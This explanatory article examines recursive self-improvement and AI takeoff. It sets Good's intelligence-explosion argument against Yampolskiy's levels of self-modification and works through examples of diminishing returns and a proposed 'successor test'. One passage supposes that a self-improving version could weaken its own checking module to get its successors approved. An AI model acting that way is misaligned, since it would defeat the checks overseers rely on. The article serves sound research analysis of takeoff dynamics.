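# Recursive self-improvement, ordinary optimisation and diminishing returns in AI takeoff

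## Two questions about machines that improve themselves

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a machine helps to build a better machine, which helps to build one that is better still, and so on. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

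Good (1962) gave an earlier sketch in more everyday terms. He supposed that once people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He thought that an "explosive development in science" would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The date was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it, and people still make the argument in nearly the same words.

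Good's explosion is one account of how machines might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe that transition as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. This is commonly called takeoff, and people describe it mainly by its speed. A slow takeoff might last decades, and a fast one months or less. The term applies whatever the cause, so a takeoff could come from machines that redesign themselves or from a great many more computers.

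Good's argument skips two steps. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good assumes design can repeat, so that a first AI creates a second and the second creates a third. Good's premises also don't determine how much better each machine is than the one before. For this reason, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It may not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if research has to wait for something that cleverer machines can't supply.

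The argument treats two questions as one. The first is what kind of change a system makes to itself. The second is whether such changes compound, so that each improvement makes the following ones come faster. An engineer can answer the first by examining how the system works. A program might rewrite its own code without performing any better, tune itself by a method that never changes, or replace its tuning method and use the new one to find the next replacement. Answering the second requires measurements of how fast progress goes, what drives it, and how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

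A system can be recursive without accelerating. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster, and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 per cent more efficient and the second another 3 per cent. After a few more passes the gain is zero. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern is plausible. The process is recursive in the plain sense, because each pass produces the program that carries out the next, yet the program ends up only about a quarter more efficient than it began.

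Progress can also be fast without being recursive. The world's stock of AI chips more than triples each year, by an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A company could leave its methods exactly as they are, run them on that growing stock of chips, and get a better AI system every year, with no system contributing anything to its successor. Yampolskiy draws the same line with memory. A system that buys more of it will speed up, but it becomes no better at improving itself; for that it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. (Real companies are messier than this, since sales of AI services help to pay for the chips. That is a feedback loop too, but it runs through the economy and not through the software.)

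### What can change inside an AI system

A program is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. An algorithm is the method those instructions express, and many different programs can express the same algorithm. For example, a program might have to find a name in an alphabetical list of a thousand. One algorithm reads from the top until it reaches the name, which may take a thousand comparisons. Another checks the middle of the list, discards the half where the name cannot be, and repeats, which takes about ten. A programmer could relabel everything in the slow program or translate it into another language, and it would still use the slow method. Switching to the halving method is a much deeper change because it replaces the algorithm, even if it alters fewer lines.

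Most modern AI systems are built on neural networks, mathematical structures made of many connected nodes. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a network's weights as the parameters that represent the strength of the connections. Weights are numbers, and a large network has billions of them. The code that runs the network can be fairly short. What the network can do depends mostly on the values of its weights, which people do not write by hand.

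Training finds good values for the weights. It needs an objective function, a rule that scores the network's output. The training program feeds the network some data, computes the score, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is a neural network trained this way on text. For most of its training, the task is to predict the next fragment of a text, and the score depends on how much probability the network gave to the fragment that actually came next. Later stages use other objectives, such as correct answers to mathematical problems.

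Ordinary training changes a network's weights and little else, which matters a good deal for the question about kind. The objective function, the network's layout and the rule for adjusting the weights all stay as the engineers set them. A network can therefore go from producing gibberish to writing working software while the method that improves it stays the same.

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To do longer work, it needs a scaffold, which is the code and prompts around the model that let it use tools and work in steps. A scaffold might run code the model has written, return the error message and prompt it to try again. The same model can do much more with a better scaffold. Since scaffolds and training programs are both ordinary code, a model that can write code can in principle rewrite either.

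The "improver" here is whatever produces the next version of a system. It may be a training program, a model in a scaffold, or an entire laboratory, including its staff, its computers and the models they use. The question about kind is whether the improver stays fixed while it improves something else, or whether it also changes and becomes better at making improvements.

Measuring an improvement requires two more terms, compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute is short for computing power. *AI Model Registries* (2024) explains that its usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. A model's training compute is the number of these steps used to train it. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method reaches last year's level with half the compute,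 algorithmic efficiency has doubled. A developer who wants a more capable model can buy more compute or get more out of each unit of it. The company with the growing stock of chips only adds compute, whereas software that improves software raises algorithmic efficiency, so algorithmic efficiency is the quantity to track when asking whether self-improvement compounds.

### Growth and acceleration

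Whether improvements compound is a question about the shape of a curve. The table follows four quantities that all start at 1.

| Year | Linear: adds 1 each year | Exponential: doubles each year | Faster than exponential: multiplies by 2, then 3, then 4 and so on | Faster than exponential, with a finite end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
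| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | no finite value |

The yearly percentage gains are much more informative here than the levels. In year 4 the last column has the lowest level, yet two years later it has no finite value. Linear growth brings a gain of 100 per cent in the first year, 50 in the second and only 17 in the sixth, because each year adds the same amount to a larger total. Exponential growth brings 100 per cent every year. In the last column the gains are 20, 25, 33, 50 and 100 per cent, and rising percentage gains like these mean that growth is faster than exponential.

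Ord shows how a single equation, common in this literature, yields most of these shapes. Write *A* for the quantity that grows, for instance algorithmic efficiency, and $\dot{A}$ for the amount that it gains per unit of time. Then

$$\dot{A} = kA^{p}$$

where *k* is a constant and the exponent *p* expresses how strongly the present level affects the speed of further gains. With *p* = 0 the level makes no difference and growth is linear. With *p* = 1 the gains keep pace with the level, which gives exponential growth. Values in between give something faster than linear and slower than exponential. With any *p* above 1, doubling the level more than doubles the speed, and the curve heads for infinity at a definite date. The last column of the table is the case *p* = 2, with *k* set to one sixth. The column of rising multipliers does not come from this equation at all. Ord's point is that growth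 of that kind exists, outruns every exponential, and still has a finite value at every date.

Cunningham and colleagues count growth as accelerating only if the growth rate itself rises. This test is stricter than the everyday sense of "acceleration", which includes exponential growth because it adds more each year than the year before. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it happens with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. Whether AI research passes the test depends on whether each gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down.

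They define "intelligence explosion" just as strictly, to mean that capability goes to infinity in finite time. Other writers mean only very rapid growth driven by machines that design better machines. The infinity comes from the equations, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen. Researchers generally assume that some limit will apply first, and that the equations are useful until then.

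### Why the subject became pressing in 2026

In his 2015 survey of the subject, Yampolskiy called recursive self-improvement purely theoretical and knew of no working example. Yet many leading AI researchers expect AI to have a larger effect than any earlier technological revolution, and Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, attribute this belief to the idea that AI will automate AI research and so start a positive feedback loop. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider it plausible that progress before 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

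During 2026 the laboratories began to report that something like this was happening. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI had already written in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to its own models. Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. It said that it had not reached that point, which was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

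These reports mostly describe who does the work, which isn't enough to determine how fast progress will be. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued that AI research gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. He may be right, but his argument repeats Good's inference and leaves out how hard the remaining research is. The computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out in the same article that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code behind the next. If so, some kind of loop existed well before 2026, and we can't infer the speed of future progress from its existence alone.

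Cunningham and his co-authors stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because writers use it in different ways, according to a note from METR, the research organisation where he works. Some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development, others only to feedback that is fully autonomous or that produces faster-than-exponential growth. The researchers instead ask how strong the feedback is. They can think of several ways an acceleration might fizzle out, such as shortages of data or of compute for experiments, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

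## Code obfuscation and optimisation within a fixed framework

In *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, a 2015 conference paper, Yampolskiy sorts programs into three levels by how deeply they change themselves: self-modification, which doesn't improve the program; self-improvement, which uses a fixed method; and recursive self-improvement, which repeatedly replaces the method. He treats these as separate classes, although strictly speaking each level includes the higher ones, since every improvement to a program's code is also a modification of it. When he wrote, software at the lower two levels was common and well understood.

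The scheme needs a definition of "better", and Yampolskiy's longer survey from the same year gives two. A program has improved if it solves the same problems faster or with less memory. It has also improved if it makes fewer errors or comes closer to the best solution, provided it stays "functionally equivalent from generation to generation". Yampolskiy concedes that these definitions suit general intelligence less well than a program with one job, because a general system may get better at one thing and worse at another.

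### Changing how code looks

Obfuscation means rewriting code so that it is hard for people to read but still does exactly what it did before. Software companies use it to stop rivals from working out how a product works, and virus writers use it to stop detection software from recognising their viruses. The techniques vary, but Yampolskiy points out that none of them is meant to change the underlying algorithm.

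A programmer could write an instruction that doubles a whole number *x* as 2 × *x*, as *x* + *x*, or as (*x* + 7) × 2 − 14. All three give the same answer for every *x*, but the last takes slightly longer to understand and requires two more operations. An obfuscating program makes thousands of substitutions like this, renames everything, and shuffles any steps whose order doesn't matter.

When a program does this to itself, the result is usually polymorphic or metamorphic code. Polymorphic code encodes the same core differently in each copy, so the stored copies look different but unpack to the same code. Metamorphic code rewrites its whole body each time, so the copies differ even when they are running.

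The formal idea behind all this is functional equivalence. Write $f_P(x)$ for the output of program *P* on input *x*, and leave it undefined if *P* never stops on that input. Programs *P* and *Q* are functionally equivalent if

$$f_P(x) = f_Q(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

with both sides undefined in the same places. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. Tools that rewrite code therefore don't rewrite first and check afterwards. They use substitutions that they know to be safe, one at a time.

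(With this definition in hand, Yampolskiy's condition on error rates looks odd. A program that makes fewer errors gives different answers from its predecessor, so the two can't be equivalent in the strict sense. He presumably means that both must attempt the same task, since otherwise there would be no point in comparing their errors.)

If a program rewrites itself a million times, and each version is equivalent to the one before, then the last version computes the same function as the first, including any wrong answers. More rewrites, or cleverer ones, would not change those answers as long as each preserves the function.

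Functionally equivalent programs have the same error rate but can run at different speeds. For example, two methods of finding a name in an alphabetical list can always give the same result, though one takes a hundred times as long. *The Concept of a Supercompiler* (Turchin, 1986) draws the same distinction between a mathematician, who treats two expressions with the same values as one function, and a computer scientist, for whom a function also includes the algorithm that computes it. A change that preserves a program's outputs can therefore still improve it by reducing the computation required. Obfuscation tends to increase the computation, as when 2*x* is rewritten as (*x* + 7) × 2 − 14.

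A program that shuffled its code for long enough would probably produce a faster version now and then, but it would lose that version at the next shuffle because nothing in the process measures speed and keeps the fastest version. If the program timed each version and kept the fastest, the same random rewriting would become a search and belong to the second level.

A virus that changes its appearance becomes harder to detect only because the scanner has stored its old form and not its new one. Once the scanner has stored both, the virus is as easy to detect as before, even though it may have rewritten every line of its code. The amount of code a system rewrites is therefore a poor guide to how much it has improved.

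### Gradient descent and genetic algorithms

At the second level the program does get better, by a search whose method stays put. Gradient descent is the search behind nearly all training of neural networks, and it's easiest to follow with a single parameter, *w*. Suppose that the measure of success is the loss $(w-3)^2$, where lower is better, and that the search starts at *w* = 11. The program doesn't need to know that the answer is 3. It works out the slope of the loss at the current *w*, which is $2(w-3)$, and then moves *w* a little way downhill:

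$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \cdot 2(w - 3)$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta$ = 0.25, the first few steps go as follows.

| Step | *w* | Slope | Next change to *w* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 16 | −4 | 64 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | −2 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Only *w* changes between step 0 and step 4. The update rule, the search space (the number line) and the loss (the squared distance from 3) stay the same. The procedure has greatly improved *w* but has not become any better at optimising. Given a new loss, such as $(w-50)^2$, it would close the distance at the same rate as before. Training a neural network applies the same procedure to billions of weights instead of *w*.

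A genetic algorithm doesn't need a slope, so it can search among things that don't vary smoothly. It keeps a population of candidates, scores each one with a fitness function, discards the worst, and makes new candidates by combining and slightly altering the best. For example, suppose the candidates are strings of eight binary digits and the fitness is the number of ones. A population of four might be 10110110 (fitness 5), 01011000 (3), 11010111 (6) and 00100100 (2), with an average fitness of 4.

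The algorithm keeps the two fittest, 11010111 and 10110110, and crosses them after the second digit. This gives 11110110 (6) and 10010111 (5). It then flips one digit at random. If that is the last digit of 11110110, the result is 11110111 (7). The new population averages 5.75, and the best score has risen from 6 to 7. After a few more rounds the algorithm will probably reach eight ones.

Only the population has changed. The programmer's rules for selecting strings, crossing them and flipping their bits are still the same. So are the space of 256 possible strings and the score, which is the count of ones in a string.

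In genetic programming, the candidates are programs, so the search does rewrite code. Yampolskiy notes that it may use a highly modular programming language so that every altered program still compiles and can be scored. He nevertheless places it at the second level, with everything else that optimises against a well-understood fitness function. The programs in the population may change greatly, but the program that runs the search does not. He thinks such a search is unlikely to make the overall algorithm fundamentally more capable.

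### Tuning the tuner

A program could also tune $\eta$, the step size in the update rule, and engineers routinely do this. The step size is a hyperparameter, a number that governs training but that training doesn't adjust. Hyperparameter search adds an outer loop that tries a value, runs the training loop with it, records how well the model performs, and tries another.

In the example above, each step multiplies the distance from 3 by $1 - 2\eta$, so we can work out what an outer loop would find. The distance starts at 8. After ten steps it is about 6.5 with $\eta$ = 0.01, about 0.86 with $\eta$ = 0.1, and less than 0.01 with $\eta$ = 0.25. With $\eta$ = 0.5 the search reaches 3 in one step. With $\eta$ = 1 it never gets closer, because *w* alternates between 11 and −5.

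An outer loop that tried these five values would pick 0.5. That counts as improving the improver, but it happens only once, because finding the best $\eta$ doesn't change the outer loop's list of values or its test, which is the distance after ten steps. On the next problem, the outer loop would try the same values in the same order.

Meta-learning goes further. Its outer loop works across many related tasks and can tune the inner loop's starting point or even its whole update rule. If the inner loop faced a family of losses $(w-c)^2$ with a different *c* each time, mostly near 50, the outer loop would soon learn to start at 50 instead of 11. In his survey of work on recursive self-improvement, Yampolskiy describes an early case from 2001, when Sepp Hochreiter built a neural network that learned an excellent learning algorithm, at least for the limited domain of quadratic functions. By Yampolskiy's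 own definition, this looks more like the second level, since the paper he cites is titled *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*. The network acquired its new way of learning through ordinary gradient descent, which the researchers had fixed in advance.

Someone could add a third loop to tune the outer one, and a fourth to tune the third. Each might well help. But any finite stack of loops has a top, and nothing in the stack tunes the top. Yampolskiy calls this arrangement non-recursive optimisation, a term that he credits to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One component of the system does the optimising, and a different component receives it. For the process to be recursive, the improvements would have to travel back to the component that makes them. (AI agents that edit training code are a harder case,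 because the code they edit may go on to train their successors.)

### Why the gains shrink

In Yampolskiy's account, diminishing returns set in quickly at this level. The search finds the easy improvements first, and later ones are rarer and smaller. Whether returns diminish, however, depends partly on the units. In the gradient descent example, the first four steps cut the loss by 48, 12, 3 and 0.75. These absolute reductions shrink, but the percentage reduction is constant because each step removes three quarters of the remaining loss.

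A cleaner case is the simplest search there is, in which a program generates *n* candidates at random, scores them all and keeps the best. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations above the average candidate. The expected quality of the best of *n* is

$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

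where $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at *x* and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of candidates that fall below *x*. The formula looks worse than it is. Any of the *n* candidates could be the best, which accounts for the factor *n*, and the other *n* − 1 must all fall below it, which accounts for the power.

| Candidates tried | Expected best (standard deviations) | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Gain per extra candidate |
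|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 | 0.0008 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 | 0.00007 |

Each tenfold increase in effort yields a smaller improvement than the one before. Counting in tenfold increases understates how sharply returns diminish, because each increase requires about ten times as much additional effort as the last. If a trial takes an hour, the first 1.54 standard deviations of improvement take ten hours and the last 0.61 take nine thousand.

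This happens because very good candidates are extremely rare under a bell curve. About one in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above average, one in 741 more than three, one in 32,000 more than four and one in 3.5 million more than five. Each further standard deviation therefore multiplies the search by a larger factor, first about 17, then 43, then 110. For large *n*, the expected best grows very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$.

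This result depends on assuming a bell curve, and other assumptions give other answers. If quality follows an exponential distribution, which has a thicker tail, each tenfold increase in candidates adds about 2.3 units to the expected best, no matter how far the search has gone. If the chance that a candidate exceeds *t* falls only as $1/t^2$, each tenfold increase multiplies the expected best by about 3.2, so later increases add more than earlier ones. Even then, each extra candidate adds less than the one before, since a hundred times the candidates give only ten times the result. Returns per candidate therefore fall in all of these cases, but how fast they fall depends on how common very good candidates are, which can't be worked out from general reasoning about search.

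The calculation also assumes that the program learns nothing from what it has found. A genetic algorithm does better because it makes new candidates from the best old ones. Suppose a program tries ten candidates, keeps the best, and draws the next ten from a bell curve centred on it, with the same spread as before. After ten rounds, it would be about 15.4 standard deviations above its starting point, compared with 2.51 if it ran the same hundred trials in a single batch. If each further round could gain as much, returns wouldn't diminish.

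An optimiser working within a fixed framework usually can't keep improving at the same rate, because variations on a good design are, on average, worse than the design itself. Suppose a program starts with a string of 100 binary digits, half of them ones, and flips one digit at random, keeping the change only if it increases the number of ones. At the start, half of all flips help, so an improvement takes two tries on average. With 90 ones it takes ten tries, and with 99 it takes a hundred. The first 25 improvements need about 68 tries in total, and the last 25 need about 382. Progress slows because there are fewer mistakes left to correct, even though the program is as capable as it was at the start.

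Shifting resources within a system eventually stops producing gains for a similar reason. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Omohundro's idea of a balance drive, in which a self-improving system moves resources from parts where a little more would hardly help to parts where it would help a lot. Suppose two parts share 100 units of memory, and each contributes the square root of its share. Moving from a 90–10 split to an even one raises the total from 12.6 to 14.1, or about 12 per cent. After that no transfer helps, because an extra unit of memory would add the same amount to either part.

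Reinvesting the gains in the search doesn't necessarily keep it from stalling either. Yudkowsky describes a hypothetical AI whose return on an amount of work *w* is log(*w*), and which adds that return to the work it does next. With natural logarithms and 1,000 units of work, the return is 6.908. After reinvestment it is 6.915, and another round raises it by less than 0.00001. Yudkowsky offers this as one of several possible cases and doesn't claim that AI research is like it, but it shows that an AI could reinvest everything it gains and still barely improve.

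### A compiler applied to its own source

A program that works directly on itself is an awkward case for this level. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a machine can run. An optimising compiler also rearranges the code so that the result runs faster. Since a compiler has source code of its own, an engineer can run it on that code, and compilers that compile their own source are common. *The Compiler Singularity* presents a small working example.

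This is the program behind Yampolskiy's gains of 20 per cent, then 3 per cent, and eventually nothing. The simplest version of the procedure stops even sooner. Suppose an old compiler, which does no optimising, translates the source *S* of the new compiler into a running program $E_0$, which is slow but does what *S* specifies. The engineer runs $E_0$ on *S* to get $E_1$, an optimised version of the same compiler, and then runs $E_1$ on *S* to get $E_2$.

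But $E_0$ and $E_1$ are both faithful translations of *S*, so they produce the same output from the same input. $E_2$ is therefore identical to $E_1$, as is every later version, and the compiler improves only once. The standard build of GCC, a widely used free compiler, uses this as a test. It compiles the compiler three times and reports an error if the last two results differ.

To get Yampolskiy's second gain of 3 per cent, the engineer has to feed in the optimised code from the previous pass instead of the original source. For example, suppose the compiler is given a loop that computes *x* to the eighth power. The loop starts with 1, then eight times over it checks a counter, multiplies the result by *x* and reduces the counter. The compiler first deletes any explicit multiplication by 1, then unrolls loops into plain sequences of steps.

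| Pass | Code after the pass | Operations | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the loop | 25 | |
| 1 | 1·*x*·*x*·*x*·*x*·*x*·*x*·*x*·*x* | 8 | 68% |
| 2 | *x*·*x*·*x*·*x*·*x*·*x*·*x*·*x* | 7 | 12.5% |
| 3 | the same | 7 | 0% |

Unrolling the loop exposed an unnecessary multiplication that the compiler couldn't detect before, and the second pass removed it. The third pass changed nothing, and more passes will never help, because neither rule can improve the code any further.

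A person who knows about repeated squaring would square *x*, square the result, and square that, using three multiplications. The compiler has no rule for repeated squaring, so it stays at seven. It has converged on the best code its rules can produce, which is far from the best possible code.

The compiler converges even though it is optimising itself, because each optimised version applies the same rules as the version before it. An engineer who used the original slow compiler for every pass would get the same sequence of programs, only later. Optimisation makes the compiler run faster but doesn't improve the code it produces. The earlier scheme, in which one component optimises another, therefore still describes what happens, even though both components share their source code.

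Optimisers that search for good code until a time limit runs out are an exception. A faster version gets through more of the search in the same time, so the speed gained on one pass improves the result of the next. The effect is weak, however. If the search resembles the best-of-*n* calculation and tries 1,000 candidates, a compiler that runs 20 per cent faster tries 1,200, and the expected best rises by about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

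Yampolskiy explains the convergence more broadly, writing that positive feedback systems always end up in an attractor, a region of states that the system can't leave. This claim is too broad. Money at compound interest is a positive feedback system, and its equation has no such region. Something in the real world will presumably stop the growth eventually, but that could happen after one doubling or after fifty. The compiler stops early because its rules are fixed, and that reason doesn't apply to a system whose rules change.

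For the percentages, Yampolskiy cites Francis Heylighen's *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), which is a philosophical reply to David Chalmers's discussion of the singularity, not a compiler benchmark. Heylighen argues that intelligence can't arise in a closed system, because it depends on rich contact with the outside world, and that superhuman intelligence can emerge only from a network of people and machines.

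Yampolskiy also calls the self-applied compiler "supercompilation" and cites Turchin's 1986 paper for it, which is a little misleading. Turchin's supercompiler doesn't have to run on itself. It runs another program with the values of its inputs left unknown, traces what it does, and writes an equivalent program with less redundancy. Turchin did want supercompilers written in the same language as the programs they transform, so that they could work on one another. But his aim was to turn a definition of a programming language into a compiler for it automatically, not to collect a series of speed-ups.

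Turchin's paper also reports that a supercompiler can turn an algorithm that goes through its data twice into one that goes through once. In his earlier work, supercompilation had derived the usual efficient procedure for subtracting binary numbers from a general method for solving equations. He even says that "supercompilation is creation of algorithms". If so, a fixed optimiser can sometimes replace a program's algorithm as well as trim its code, which is more than Yampolskiy's description suggests. These examples do not show that the optimiser can replace its own method.

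Yudkowsky used the self-optimising compiler as an example some years before Yampolskiy. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) compares it to a man with a salary of $100,000 who buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him each year. His income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there, though he thinks that using past earnings to raise future earnings is the power of recursion. If he put most of the interest into more bonds each year, his wealth would compound.

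Yudkowsky's test distinguishes these cases by dropping some money on the man from the sky and seeing whether his rate of earning rises as a result. It rises if he habitually invests what he finds, but not if he only ever bought the one bond. The compiler fails the same test, because if the engineer is given a version that runs ten times faster, her next compilation finishes sooner but yields the same code.

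Robin Hanson, an economist, objected in the comments that "recursive" was ambiguous. If it means that growth accelerates, then whether any given system is recursive is an open question. If it means a loop in which each factor encourages the next, the loop may or may not lead to acceleration. Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither, and that a process fed back into itself can stay stuck for a very long time if its output is flat or bounded. He gave this as the reason self-optimising compilers don't take off.

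Ord, among others, uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, including cases where an AI takes its own files as input and improves them, which is close to what the compiler does. The compiler doesn't qualify under Yampolskiy's narrower definition, because it never replaces its method. His definition is more helpful for asking whether recursive self-improvement differs in kind from ordinary optimisation, because it depends on what happens to the improver rather than on whose files are being edited.

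In Turchin's design, people write the supercompiler's new methods, and the supercompiler only applies them. He divides it into a small core, which guarantees that the new program is equivalent to the old one, and a strategy, which controls how the core works. The core is "not going to change with time", so programmers can check it once and then trust it. The strategy will constantly change and grow, but if the core is correct, a mistake in the strategy can only make the new program slow, not wrong. Turchin expected the strategy to grow as "the methods we use" became more sophisticated, and by "we" he meant the people working on the supercompiler.

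## Strong recursive self-improvement and how to recognise it

With the supercompiler, people still had to devise new methods. At the third level, the program devises them itself. Yampolskiy defines recursive self-improvement, which he also calls strong self-improvement, as the ability of a program to replace its original algorithm with a completely different approach, and to do so several times. Each new version should be better than the original algorithm at optimising later versions.

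The last condition compares every version with the original, not with its predecessor. Under a literal reading, a program could improve its method once, get worse at every later step, and still qualify until it was no better than the original. It makes more sense to require that each version be better than its predecessor at producing a successor.

Yampolskiy doesn't specify how different a "completely different approach" has to be. It clearly includes switching from reading a list top to bottom to repeatedly halving it, which changes the algorithm, but not changing the step size in gradient descent. Engineers also alter the update rule, for example by adding a fraction of the previous step to the current one, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is a new approach. The condition about successors is easier to check because it concerns results.

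That condition also explains why, as noted earlier, inventing a better kind of memory counts but buying more memory doesn't. A system with twice the memory may well produce a better successor, but the old system would have done equally well with the same extra memory. A faster kind of memory lets the system do more with the same resources in every later round.

Yampolskiy complicates this slightly by adding that better hardware mostly speeds a system up, and that "meta-improvements" require new algorithms. His remarks are consistent if improvement is measured by how much a system can do with a fixed budget. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) measures research capability in roughly this way, by how cheaply a system can complete a fixed set of tasks while the prices of its resources stay the same. A fall in the price of memory therefore doesn't count as a gain in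 the system's capability.

### The successor test

The condition about successors can be turned into a test. Give version *n* and version *n* + 1 the same budget, have each build a successor, and compare the two successors. Write $B(v, s, b)$ for the program that version *v* builds when it starts from program *s* with budget *b*, and *Q* for the quality of a program. Version *n* + 1 is the better improver if

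$$Q(B(v_{n+1}, s, b)) > Q(B(v_n, s, b))$$

Both versions must start from the same program *s*, or the newer one may do better only because it started from a better program. In the earlier example of gradient descent, a search at *w* = 5 moves to 4 in one step, and a search at *w* = 4 moves to 3.5. The second result is closer to the answer of 3, but the method is the same. If both searches started from 11, both would move to 7.

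The table applies the test to four imaginary programs. Each number is the percentage by which a version improves the same starting program with the same budget.

| Program | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 25 | 26 |
| D | 20 | 24 | 27 | 29 |

Program A behaves like the self-applied compiler, whose later versions run faster but produce the same code. Program B improves its method once. Program C satisfies Yampolskiy's wording because every later version beats the first, even though version 3 is worse than version 2. Only program D passes in every round, but its gains are shrinking.

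Passing the test in every round doesn't show that the method has changed. Tuning the step size a little better each time could produce program D's figures, so an engineer would still have to inspect the program. The speed of progress can't replace the test either. Burtsev points out that a self-amplifying process may at first be too weak to distinguish from ordinary progress, and he recommends measuring the feedback over successive development cycles.

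In practice, the test could take a great deal of work. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Alexey Turchin, 2018) reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1 per cent improvement in a new version of a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. Turchin's example is a score of 5,050 wins to 4,950, but with no draws, a program that was no better would do at least that well about one time in six. A tester would need about 40,000 games before the expected lead reached two standard deviations. Each trial in the successor test means building a whole program instead of playing a game.

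It is also hard to choose *Q*. If *Q* measures how well a successor solves ordinary problems, a version could win by building a successor that solves them very well but is bad at building other systems. To rule this out, the tester could have the successors build their own successors, but the same doubt applies to those. Eventually the tester has to accept an ordinary measure of performance. The result may also depend on the time budget, since a version that plans carefully could lose when given an hour but win when given a month.

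No number of successful rounds guarantees that the next will succeed. Yampolskiy suggests classifying systems by how many fundamental improvements they can make, starting with one, and he leaves open whether the number could be infinite. A failed round also doesn't prove that further improvement is impossible. If every small change to a design makes it worse and only a large one would help, a program might have to pass through a worse version to reach a better one.

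Yampolskiy also asks whether some part of the program must stay fixed, such as its goals or the module that checks new versions. He compares such code to stretches of DNA that related species share almost unchanged. The successor test can't answer this question because it compares only what the versions produce. If the checking module can change, a version might weaken it to get its successors approved. If the module is fixed, its mistakes are permanent and affect the check on every later version.

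### Direct and indirect improvement

Yampolskiy calls self-improvement direct if the system makes all the changes, and indirect if the work is shared between people and a program or among several artificial systems. Programmers already do a limited version of the indirect kind when they use ever better software tools to write better AI. He hesitates to call that self-improvement, though, because the programmers themselves aren't upgraded.

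Burtsev avoids this difficulty by treating recursive self-improvement as a property of the whole research and development system, which may include researchers, laboratories, computers and evaluation procedures. He also separates autonomy from what he calls operational closure, the fraction of a potential gain that makes it through the development process. Suppose a new model could make research 20 per cent more productive, but half of that gain is lost because reviewers can't keep up. Closure is then a half and the actual gain is 10 per cent. A fully autonomous system can have lower closure than a team with many people if most of the system's output fails evaluation and the team checks its AI's work efficiently.

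The successor test can be applied to a mixed team with some changes. The budget must include people's time. The test also needs comparable teams, some with the old model and some with the new one, because people who did the task twice would remember what worked the first time. It should exclude gains from outside, such as those from hiring better researchers, just as a test of a system alone should exclude gains from added memory.

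### The Gödel machine

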